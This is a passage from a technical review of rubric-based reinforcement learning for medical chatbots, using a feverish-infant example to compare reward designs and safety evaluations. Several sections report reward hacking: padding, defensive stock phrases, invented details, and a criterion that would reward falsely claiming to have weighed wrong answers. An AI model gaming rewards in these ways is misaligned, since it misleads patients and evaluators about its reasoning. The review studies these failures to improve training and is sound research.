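ClinAlign's reinforcement learning did generalise. Training on criteria derived from its principles raised the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model than the one in the pilot, from 46.8 to 59.5 on HealthBench and from 15.0 to 33.4 on the Hard subset. However, these runs used different questions from the pilot, so ClinAlign never compared imitation and reinforcement learning on the same data. The runs were also short, and performance typically stopped improving within 20 updates. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*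 trained for 300 updates, and most of the loss of appropriateness occurred in the first 50. Stopping early may have limited this loss in ClinAlign's models, but its main results do not include the consensus criteria that would show whether it did.

For a developer who already has a large set of well-chosen answers, imitation looks like the better first step. It is cheap, and it is the only training method in the table that made answers more appropriate. The developer should still check that the model has not lost medical knowledge.

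### Revising the answer instead of the model

Lyu and colleagues also turned their principles into a tool that a model can call while answering. The tool writes criteria for the question the same way as for training, and the model then revises its draft to meet them. This raised the HealthBench Hard scores of every model they tried, without any training. More calls helped at first, but the gains levelled off after a few. Lyu and colleagues think the first revisions fix the major omissions and leave errors that more feedback of the same kind cannot easily correct.

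The early gains fit Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that an untrained model satisfied far more of a rubric when the rubric was provided to it. Revision also doesn't change the model's other abilities, and developers can update the criteria as soon as a guideline changes. But every answer takes longer and costs more, and the revised answer can only be as good as the criteria. ClinAlign's criteria omit details such as NICE's two-hour limit. Revision might also encourage padding, which a score on HealthBench Hard would not reveal.

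### A correct referral by luck

Suppose a parent writes only "My baby has a fever." The baby is two months old, has a temperature of 38.5 °C and is in no immediate danger. A good conversation has three steps. The model first rules out an emergency by asking whether the baby is struggling to breathe or hard to wake. It then investigates by asking for the baby's age and temperature. Finally, it refers the baby for an in-person assessment within two hours.

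GRPO might sample these four conversations, with 1 for a step done correctly and 0 for a step missed or done wrongly:

| Conversation | Rule out | Investigate | Refer | Final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful, but suggests an appointment tomorrow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks nothing, but guesses the right referral | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks nothing and advises waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

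The final-answer rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the complete conversation and the lucky guess get an advantage of +1, and the other two get −1. GRPO applies each conversation's advantage to everything the model wrote in it. Training therefore discourages the good questions in the careful conversation and reinforces guessing without asking any.

A step reward compares the conversations separately at each step. For both ruling out an emergency and investigating, the complete and careful conversations get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. The advantages match those from the final answer only at the referral.

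With enough cases, the final-answer reward can also train a model to ask questions, because asking the baby's age improves referrals on average. But the model is slow to learn questions that rarely change the outcome. If one feverish baby in 100 is struggling to breathe, asking about breathing changes the correct advice only for that baby and raises the average reward by at most 0.01. That baby needs an ambulance, and a two-hour referral would be dangerously slow.

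### Rewarding the use of evidence

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested step rewards on models that can search medical sources before answering exam-style questions. At each step, the model writes its reasoning, then either searches or answers. The criteria follow five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision.

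Clinicians helped design 26 initial criteria. A language model tested these on 300 examples, merged criteria that nearly always agreed, removed those almost always or almost never met, and rewrote those that seldom applied. A medical expert edited the 15 that remained. During training, the criteria for each step depend on what the medical model has done and seen. For example, a search counts toward "acquire", and a step that follows retrieved evidence counts toward "appraise" and "apply".

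Each step's advantage combines the final result with the step's own score:

step's total advantage = final-answer advantage + λ × step advantage

The method compares a step only with other steps that followed similar evidence. By the third step of the fever example, the careful model has the baby's age and the lucky one does not, so comparing their reasoning directly would be unfair.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with giving the whole attempt one score on the same kind of criteria. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

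| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (search only) | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Final answer | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Final answer and one process score per attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Final answer and a process score per step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

The process criteria added almost nothing when the model got one score for the whole attempt, but they added 6.8 and 4.7 points when it got a score for each step. This is good evidence that steps need to be scored separately. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of 10.8 points over final-answer training, but its tables support the abstract's figure of 5.8.) The gain was uneven. More than half of the 4B model's improvement came from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where its score rose from 39.0 to 56.5. Its score on health questions from MMLU-Pro fell from 66.1 to 63.5.

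The size of the effect is surprising because Zhang and colleagues set λ to only 0.05. In the fever example, the careful model's first question would have a total advantage of −1 + 0.05 = −0.95, so training would still discourage it. λ would have to be greater than 1 to reverse that. But if all four conversations ended in the right referral, the final-answer advantages would all be zero and only the step scores would provide a signal. Such ties may account for much of the benefit.

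The process scores also improved. On the 4B model, the score for acquiring evidence was 53.9 with step rewards and 41.4 with one score per attempt. These scores come from the criteria used in training, so they are weaker evidence than accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues left out the criteria for one stage, that stage's score usually fell the most. But leaving out the "ask" criteria lowered the "assess" score by 4.8 points and the "ask" score by 3.2, apparently because a poorly framed question does harm several steps later.

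One of the 15 criteria could teach the model to describe mistakes it didn't make. It requires the model to name a tempting but wrong answer, explain what counts against it and switch to a better one. A model that identifies the high-risk baby immediately can meet this criterion only by falsely claiming to have considered something else first. The criterion would be fairer if it applied only when the model had started with a wrong answer.

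Too much weight on the process can also make answers worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), another project on medical reasoning from retrieved evidence, varied the weight on faithfulness to that evidence. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 increased accuracy from 74.56 to 75.12 and one faithfulness score from 58.7 to 82.6. At a weight of 1.0, that score reached 86.2, but the model began to hedge and accuracy dropped to 74.05. The differences in accuracy are small, but hedging is a serious fault if a parent needs a direct instruction.

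### Rules that need no judge

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, avoided the cost of a judge by rewarding features that a program can check:

reward = 10 × accuracy + reasoning format + 0.5 × consistency

Accuracy is 1 for the correct multiple-choice answer and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the model separates its reasoning from its conclusion and divides the reasoning into an intuitive and an analytical part, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning. Consistency is the share of the text that is on task, which discourages problems such as drifting into another language.

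The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on MedQA questions. In some runs, they first trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. Language models then counted the unsupported or invented claims in each answer.

| Training | MedQA accuracy | False claims per answer | MedMCQA accuracy | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.95 | 0.69 | 46.78 | 0.40 |
| GRPO, mainly for accuracy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 49.87 | 0.85 |
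| Clinical-R1's reward | 52.41 | 1.06 | 55.13 | 0.64 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 51.07 | 0.81 | 48.86 | 0.81 |
| Imitation, then Clinical-R1's reward | 53.07 | 0.76 | 58.10 | 0.66 |

Training with Clinical-R1's reward produced fewer false claims than ordinary GRPO in every comparison here, but more than the untrained model. The best version roughly doubled the number of accurate claims, so a smaller share of its claims were false. A patient reading a whole answer would still see slightly more false claims than before training.

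The rules check the form of the reasoning but not its content. An answer could get the full format score for reasoning that a two-month-old with a fever is at low risk because the baby is feeding well, if its conclusion refers to that reasoning. Correctness earns a much larger reward, so this seldom matters when some attempts at a question are right and others wrong. But when all five attempts are wrong, their rewards differ only in format and consistency, and training reinforces the wrong answer that scores highest on those two.

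Starting with imitation helped Clinical-R1 but not FaithMed. FaithMed models that first imitated 15,900 worked examples scored slightly lower on average than those trained with step rewards from the start (47.1 against 47.8 for the smaller model, 59.5 against 61.2 for the larger). Imitation alone nearly doubled the 4B model's score on medical calculations, from 29.6 to 57.8, but lowered its score on MedMCQA, a test of medical knowledge, from 63.4 to 56.1, even though the worked examples included questions from both tests.

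### Practising on simulated patients

Exam questions supply all the facts at once, but a parent supplies them gradually and may leave out the most important one. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Baichuan-M2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to hold conversations with a simulated patient. A set of language models plays the patient, following a script that combines a real, de-identified medical record with an invented personality and social background. One part writes the replies, another checks them against the record, and a third decides when the conversation should end.

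After each exchange, a separate model uses a section of the conversation to write criteria for rewarding the policy's next reply. If a parent has given the baby's temperature but not the age, the criteria can reward asking for the age. A fixed rubric written for the opening message could not adapt to later turns.

To train the criteria writer, experts selected and weighted criteria for a set of cases, and language models expanded these into a larger collection. On 100 test cases, the trained writer's criteria matched the experts' 92.7% of the time, as judged by GPT-4.1. But two criteria counted as a match if they addressed the same aspect of the answer. "Seen within two hours" would match "seen within 24 hours" because both concern urgency, so the test could have missed a dangerous error.

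The team also added a bonus for short answers, equal to 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens. A 400-token answer can get a bonus of 0.2, and a 1,600-token answer can get 0.1. An answer is eligible only if it scores near the top of its group on the criteria and the group's scores are already high, so the policy cannot increase its reward by giving short, useless answers. On a sample of HealthBench questions, answers became shorter while scores continued to rise.

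*Baichuan-M2* scored 60.1 on HealthBench and 34.7 on the Hard subset. Its training also included imitation of two million examples and two other stages of reinforcement learning, so these scores do not isolate the simulated patient's contribution. The reward covers one reply at a time, so a question that becomes useful three turns later earns credit only if the criteria already cover it. The team planned to extend training to whole conversations.

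Its successor, *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), came five months later and divides a consultation into four stages: taking the history, listing possible causes, choosing tests and making a diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and a conversation moves to the next stage of training only if its score passes a threshold. This keeps the model from training to diagnose from a history that missed the main symptom.

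Within a conversation, a second check looks for faults in each turn, such as a repeated question or a safety risk. It multiplies the conversation's reward by a penalty factor for that turn only:

turn's advantage = (penalty factor × conversation's reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a conversation earns 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A turn without faults has a factor of 1 and an advantage of +2. A stiffly phrased turn might have a factor of 0.9, which lowers its advantage to +1.2. A turn that repeats a question might have a factor of 0.1, which lowers its advantage to −5.2, so training strongly discourages that turn while still reinforcing the rest of the conversation.

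Because the penalty factor multiplies the reward for the whole conversation, it has no effect when that reward is zero, and the method penalizes a dangerous turn no more than a harmless one. The method also looks for faults in what the model wrote. If the model never asks about the baby's breathing, that omission may lower the reward for the conversation, but the method won't penalize any particular turn for it unless someone has defined the omission as a fault.

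*Baichuan-M3* also checks individual claims when it trains the model to give health advice. One model splits an answer into separate factual statements, and another searches medical sources to check them. With this check, the share of claims that the sources contradicted fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. The penalty for false claims stays close to zero until an answer scores above about 0.75 on its criteria, so that the policy doesn't become overly cautious early in training. A mediocre answer therefore loses almost no reward for a false and dangerous claim, which is nearly the reverse of a safety veto.

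On ScanBench, the team's own test of 303 simulated cases, the model scored 74.9 for its history-taking questions. GPT-5.2 scored 62.5, and experienced physicians scored more than 20 points below the model. For spotting safety risks, the model scored 75.8 and the physicians 40.1. But ScanBench checks an average of 29 items per case, and a physician may have good reasons to ask fewer questions. The model had also trained for this kind of consultation.

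### Unreliable patients, extra judging and the order of steps

A simulated patient's mistakes can distort what the policy learns. *Baichuan-M2* reports that small models playing the patient gave away information too early, contradicted the record and ended conversations at the wrong time. If the simulated parent always mentions unprompted that the baby is hard to wake, the policy can score well without learning to ask. If the parent wrongly reports normal breathing, the policy might lose points for correctly referring them to the nearest hospital, because the record calls for an ambulance. The team removed conversations with obvious faults, such as the patient and doctor swapping roles, but plausible wrong details are harder to detect.

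More realistic simulated patients, who took the initiative, also disrupted the consultations and made them hard to reproduce, so *Baichuan-M3* switched to passive patients who mainly answer questions. In a quarter of its training conversations, a scripted question from an anxious patient interrupts the consultation. Real parents interrupt, change their minds and volunteer irrelevant details more often than that, so a policy trained mostly on cooperative patients may handle them poorly.

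The criteria also need updating during training. *Baichuan-M3* reports that its earlier criteria were highly prone to reward hacking, including padding, defensive stock phrases and invented details. It attributes this to criteria based only on the question, which never change, so the policy can learn to exploit them. The new system searches high-scoring answers for hidden faults and drafts criteria that penalize them, and human experts check the drafts. The system adds a new criterion to training only if the policy often violates it, and removes it once violations have nearly stopped. This keeps the reward focused on current problems, though a fault could return after its criterion is removed.

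Step rewards also require more judging. Training on final answers alone needs no judge, because a program can check them. FaithMed's training produced 76,800 attempts (300 × 32 × 8), so judging three steps per attempt, with one call per step, would take about 230,000 calls. If the judge gets one step in ten wrong, 27% of three-step attempts will contain at least one wrong verdict (1 − 0.9³). However, each mistake mainly affects its own step, whereas a wrong verdict on the final answer affects everything the model wrote.

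The order of steps is a harder problem, because protocols fix only part of it. A model can ask about the baby's breathing, age and temperature in any of six orders, or in one message. Rewarding only one order would penalise the other five, which are also good. If the parent has already given the age, a criterion that requires the model to ask for it would teach the model to request information it already has.

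Criteria can avoid this by specifying only what must come first, such as "finds out whether the baby is struggling to breathe before giving any home-care advice". FaithMed partly does so by choosing criteria according to what the model has done and seen, rather than by step number. *Baichuan-M3* is more rigid because its four stages end in a diagnosis, but the parent of a feverish two-month-old needs a referral before anyone can make a diagnosis. GEAR's graph of prerequisites could help decide which criteria apply at each turn, although GEAR gives the whole answer a single reward.

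FaithMed's sources include clinical guidelines, but its criteria test how well the model uses evidence, not whether it follows a particular guideline. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier project, *Med-PRM* (2025), whose title describes its rewards as "stepwise, guideline-verified". NICE's fever guideline would suit that approach. Developers could turn each gate into a criterion for the turn where it applies and leave the order of the other questions open.

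## Testing whether the trained model is safer

Most projects that trained models on criteria also report a measure of safety. Some tested how well a model judges other models' answers, and others tested the model's own answers, but very few asked clinicians to look for harm.

### From spotting errors to patients' outcomes

Safety recognition, the ability to spot violations in other answers, is the weakest evidence that the trained model is safer. A model may correctly mark as dangerous an answer that tells the parent of a feverish two-month-old to wait until morning. The same model may still leave an urgent referral out of its own answer, because it has to produce the referral without a cue.

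The other kinds of evidence concern safety conduct, meaning how often a model's own answers are free of violations. Scores on criteria like those used in training show that the model learned to satisfy the reward, whether or not the reward was right. Held-out physician criteria are a better test because the model was not trained on them. But a judge still has to apply them, and they cover only the mistakes that the physicians foresaw.

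Clinicians who review answers without knowing which model wrote them can notice mistakes that the criteria don't cover. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this kind of review, but its clinician rated only the trained model's answers. Patient outcomes would be the strongest evidence, because a correct referral in the sixth paragraph of an answer protects a baby only if the parent reads that far and acts on it.

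The table lists the training studies in this order, with one safety figure for each. Arrows point from the model before training to the model after training.

| Kind of evidence | Project | Safety figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising violations | ProMedical | 65.6% → 87.4% of safety comparisons right |
| Criteria like those in training | ORBIT | Emergency referrals, 9.3 → 39.9 |
| Criteria like those in training | Baichuan-M3 | Spotting safety risks, 75.8 (physicians 40.1) |
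| Language models' review without the training criteria | Mahmoud and colleagues | Safety rating, 5.76 → 5.61 out of 7 |
| Language models' review without the training criteria | Clinical-R1 | False claims per MedQA answer, 0.69 → 1.06 |
| Clinicians' criteria from outside the training data | ClinAlign | Safety and ethics, 66.1 → 81.7 |
| Clinicians' criteria from outside the training data | Yang and colleagues | Safety and effectiveness combined, 0.418 out of 1 |
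| Clinicians' criteria from outside the training data | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Appropriateness, 54.1 → 36.8 with ProRubric |
| Clinician review | Ahmadi and colleagues | 8 of 56 answers could cause serious harm; no figure before training |
| Outcomes with patients | None of these projects | – |

Rubrics as Rewards, GEAR and the alternating method are missing because the results given for them earlier are total HealthBench scores, which do not separate safety from other aspects of performance. FaithMed is missing because its main results measure accuracy on medical benchmarks.

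ClinAlign and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both used outside criteria and tested the model before and after training, but their results point in opposite directions. ClinAlign used a small general test of safety and ethics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured appropriateness, which depends on whether the key decision is right and easy to find. A model that learned to add warnings to every answer could improve on the safety test and get worse on appropriateness.

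### When training and test criteria share a source

Suppose one panel of physicians writes criteria for 5,000 questions, and a developer trains on 4,000 and tests on the other 1,000. If the panel gives points for listing warning signs but never penalises putting the referral where a patient could miss it, the model will learn to write long lists of warning signs, and those lists will also score well on the test. A higher score could therefore mean that the advice is better, that it fits the panel's habits more closely, or both, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

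A test that comes from the same panel as the training criteria cannot reveal where the panel was wrong. This would not matter if the panel were right about everything, because the training is meant to teach the model what the panel rewards.

The overlap between training and test criteria is not always obvious. Yang and colleagues argue that they avoided circular evaluation by testing on HealthBench's original criteria rather than their own 29, but those 29 came from HealthBench. Their test on CSEDB avoids this problem.

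Using the same judge in training and testing causes a similar problem even when the criteria are independent, because the judge will probably make the same mistakes in both.

Developers can check for both problems by measuring the gain twice, once with the original source and judge and once with an outside benchmark and a judge from another model family. If a model gains ten points on the first test and two on the second, much of the improvement is probably specific to the source or the judge. The gap doesn't prove this, because the outside test might just be harder to improve on.

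### Fifty-six answers about the heart

Ahmadi and colleagues wanted a model that could run on a single workstation, so that patients' data need not go to an outside company. They selected the heart-related questions from Gunjal and colleagues' training set, which has model-written rubrics. They used half of them to fine-tune Qwen3-14B on reference answers, and the other half for 1,000 steps of GRPO, with one question and six answers per step. GPT-OSS-120B judged each criterion separately, and the most successful version of the reward was

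reward = 20 × score^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + n) / log 26)

The score is the share of positive points the answer earned minus half the share of negative points it incurred, with a minimum of zero. This gives partial credit, which matters for GRPO because it learns from score differences within a group of answers. Only 21 of the 6,000 answers written during one training run would have passed an all-or-nothing test, so almost every group would have tied at zero.

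The team tested the models on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, about 1 trillion parameters | 0.570 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-14B, the reward above | 0.502 |
| Qwen3-14B, whole-list score | 0.412 |
| Qwen3-14B, weighted sum with fixed weights | 0.396 |
| Qwen3-14B before GRPO | 0.362 |

The gain in accuracy from 0.362 to 0.502 is far too large to be chance. The starting model was already fine-tuned, so the gain comes from reinforcement learning. The F1 scores (0.532 before, 0.668 after) add no information, because for every model they equal 2 × accuracy / (1 + accuracy). That happens when a test has no true negatives, so "accuracy" here seems to be the share of answers that passed.

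It is less clear why this reward did so much better than the other two. Ahmadi and colleagues partly credit the bonus for long rubrics, the last factor in the formula. But all six answers to a question share one rubric and get the same bonus, so it cancels out when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

Answer length may explain the result better. The trained model took 9.9 seconds per answer on average, compared with 5.4 before GRPO and about 6.2 for the versions trained on the other two rewards. The team notes that shorter answers are less likely to cover every criterion. So this may partly be another case of training on criteria raising coverage by making answers longer.

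Physicians wrote the test criteria and a model generated the training criteria, which is a strength. However, the same judge graded answers in both training and testing. When the team had it grade 50 answers a second time, its grades matched on more than 95% of criteria, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that its grades are correct.

One of the paper's sample criteria, "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", has a weight of −2, so under the formula an answer loses points for avoiding unsafe instructions. The sample is only illustrative, so this may be a slip in the paper. But if the training data contain the same mismatch between wording and weight, the reward penalised safe behaviour, so anyone reusing the data should check for it.

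A practising clinician then reviewed the trained model's answers to 56 heart-related questions.

| Clinician's verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 34 | 60.7% |
| Acceptable, or acceptable with minor issues | 43 | 76.8% |
| Ready for a patient | 35 | 62.5% |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1.8% |
| Could cause serious or life-threatening harm if acted on without further clinical input | 8 | 14.3% |

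The paper's abstract gives the share of unsafe answers as under 2%. That figure is based on one unsafe answer, and its 95% confidence interval reaches 9.4%. The last row is more useful for a patient who has only the chatbot's answer. It counts eight answers that could kill someone who follows them, and it is hard to see why these would not be labeled "unsafe".

The clinician did not rate answers from the model as it was before GRPO, so the review cannot show whether training made the answers safer or less safe. Rating a second set of 56 answers, from the earlier model, would have revealed only a large difference. The trained model gave 8 harmful answers, and the earlier model would have had to give about 17 for the difference to be statistically significant. Ahmadi and colleagues call the clinician independent, but the clinician is also a co-author. They describe the review as preliminary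 and say a larger one is under way.

The clinician noted an incorrect fact in only one of the 56 answers. Nine failed to ask for clinical details, five missed an emergency referral and four gave false reassurance. Awareness of context got the lowest average rating, 2.64 out of 5.

### What NOHARM counts as harm

Omissions were also the main problem in a much broader test of language models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; since revised with newer models) describes a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten specialties, including allergy and pulmonology. Physicians changed the details to protect patients, and the benchmark includes only cases approved by every specialist who reviewed them.

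The rubrics list actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular test or sending the patient to an emergency department. Eight language models proposed 17,278 good and bad actions, and the team merged similar ones into 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | When a model makes a severe error |
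|---|---|---|
| 9 | Essential | It leaves the action out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Never |
| 1 | Dangerous | It recommends the action |

Intermediate ratings mark mild and moderate errors. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe, so the benchmark probably undercounts severe harm.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the judge found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that repeating the infusion cautiously was reasonable and recommended doing so, with other drugs to lessen the reaction.

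Wu and colleagues tested 28 models, whose recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.6% of cases. The best models made about a third as many of these errors as weaker ones. A hypothetical plan that only reassured the patient was more harmful than any model, so withholding recommendations is not a safe default on this benchmark.

More than 80% of the severe errors on NOHARM were omissions. If failures in training are similar, a veto like ProMedical's would miss most of them, because it covers only errors of commission. The exact share is less certain than the finding that most severe errors were omissions, because a judge may count an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and because the share depends on how many essential and dangerous actions each rubric lists.

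A model can omit less by writing more, and Wu and colleagues found that longer answers did cover more of the appropriate actions. They therefore lower a model's coverage score in proportion to how far its answer exceeds the longest expert-derived reference answer. The penalty barely changed the ranking of the models, which is reassuring for testing. The same may not hold in training, where a policy could learn to pad every answer up to the length at which the penalty starts.

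Scores on other benchmarks predict these results only roughly. The figures below are medians of R², the share of the variation in one score that another score accounts for.

| Models compared | Overall NOHARM score | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Top half only | 0.20 | 0.09 |

A developer choosing between two leading models would therefore learn little about severe errors from their scores on medical knowledge or general reasoning. Part of the drop in correlation is statistical, because any correlation shrinks when the models compared are nearly equal. The drop doesn't show that knowledge stops mattering for safety among the best models, but knowledge scores are not a substitute for measuring safety.

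Wu and colleagues released 30% of the cases publicly and kept the rest private. To see what cheating would look like, they built two systems with access to the public answers. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones, and none of the real models showed this gap. The check can detect memorised answers, but it would not detect a model that had learned the general preferences of the physicians who wrote both sets.

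The team also tested whether physicians use good advice. In a randomized study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Plans were better when the physicians could use AI. But those who consulted the assistant sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average, and they often left out essential actions that it had suggested. If physicians ignore such suggestions, a safer model will prevent less harm than its score implies.

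NOHARM's cases are mostly low-urgency, and its questions come from doctors. It therefore shows little about how a model would handle a worried parent's one-line message, where the most important omission may be failing to ask a question.

### A supervised chatbot in a clinic

Studies with real patients have begun, though not yet with models trained on medical criteria. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, which 98 of them attended. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

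A physician watched every chat live and had instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that someone might come to harm
- significant distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm from the conversation
- a request from the patient to stop

No physician stopped any of the 100 chats, but with a sample that small, the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

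Brodeur and colleagues report three occasions when physicians stepped in without stopping the chat. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

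Ruling out an emergency and explaining when to seek urgent care are both gates in a protocol like NICE's, so at least twice a physician supplied or completed the kind of step that matters most. The physicians also spoke to every patient right after the chat and could correct errors. The absence of stops is therefore good evidence that AMIE can take histories under close supervision, but weak evidence about what would happen without supervision.

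Eight weeks later, the researchers checked each patient's records. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. Physicians also compared AMIE's treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the doctors had met the patients and many had read AMIE's transcript. Neither patients nor doctors saw AMIE's plans, so nobody acted on them.

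The study had no comparison group, and the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through. Neither model was fine-tuned for medicine. AMIE instead relied on detailed instructions that the team refined with clinicians, so the results cannot show whether training on criteria helps. The study is more useful as an example of how to supervise a trial that could test this.

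### A fair comparison

To find out whether criteria make a model safer than preference labels do, researchers would need to train the same model both ways and have clinicians look for harm. ClinAlign's data would suit this well, because each of its 7,034 questions has a choice made by three physicians as well as a rubric that physicians revised. The comparison could run as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the physicians' choices, and train one version of the model on its scores.
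2. Train the other version on a judge's verdicts on the physicians' rubrics. Use the same questions, starting model, number of steps and limit on answer length.
3. Repeat both kinds of training several times, since a single run may turn out well or badly by luck.
4. Collect new cases from a source that played no part in the training.
5. Have clinicians who did not write the rubrics read the answers in random order, without knowing how each model was trained. They record whether a patient who followed the answer could come to severe harm, including through something it leaves out.

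The first step uses physicians' choices instead of ordinary users' labels so that both versions are trained on physicians' judgement. Otherwise the rubrics might do better only because physicians wrote them. The clinicians should also rate the model before either kind of training, because both kinds could make it worse. They should count needless emergency referrals too, since a model that sent everyone to hospital would rarely miss an emergency but would give poor advice.

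Even with the same KL penalty, the two versions may end up at different distances from the starting model, so researchers should report those distances too. They should also decide in advance how to choose the final checkpoint. Blinding will be imperfect if one version writes much longer answers. Shortening those answers would hide a real fault, so it is better to leave them unchanged and ask the clinicians to guess which version they are reading. In the AMIE study, such guesses were right 59% of the time.

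The number of cases depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose severe harm falls from 10% of answers to 5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Those choices give the constants 0.84 and 1.96, and the average of the two rates is 7.5%:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)²

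n = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025 ≈ 435 cases per arm

With 435 cases in each arm, clinicians would expect to find about 44 harmful answers from one version and 22 from the other. Detecting a change in rarer harms would take far more cases, about 2,300 per arm for a fall from 2% to 1%.

The cases must be independent, so ten rewordings of one case do not count as ten new cases. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and results for versions of the same case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + 10 × the correlation, which makes the benchmark equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent cases.

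Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed. If both versions fail on the same 3% of cases, for example, about 280 cases are enough, because the comparison depends only on cases where exactly one version fails. Mistakes by the clinicians increase the number needed. If they miss a fifth of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones, the apparent failure rates become 9.8% and 5.9%, and testing each version on different cases would take about 745 cases per version.

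Even so, the cost is modest. If three clinicians each spent five minutes per answer on 870 answers, they would need about 218 hours in total, roughly a third of the physician time that ClinAlign used. At ClinAlign's rate of $24 an hour, the review would cost about $5,200, though reviewing several training runs would multiply that cost.

None of the training studies in the table made this comparison. ProMedical comes closest with a chart comparing the HealthBench scores of a policy trained on ordinary preference data with those of policies trained on criteria, but the chart does not measure harm. ClinAlign had the data needed for this comparison but used it to compare different kinds of rubric.

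The next step would be a trial with patients, which would need to measure a more common outcome than death or serious injury. For feverish babies under three months, researchers could measure how many were assessed face to face within two hours of the parent's first message. Physicians could watch the conversations under preset stopping rules, as they did in Boston, and the researchers would have to count every correction and every stop.
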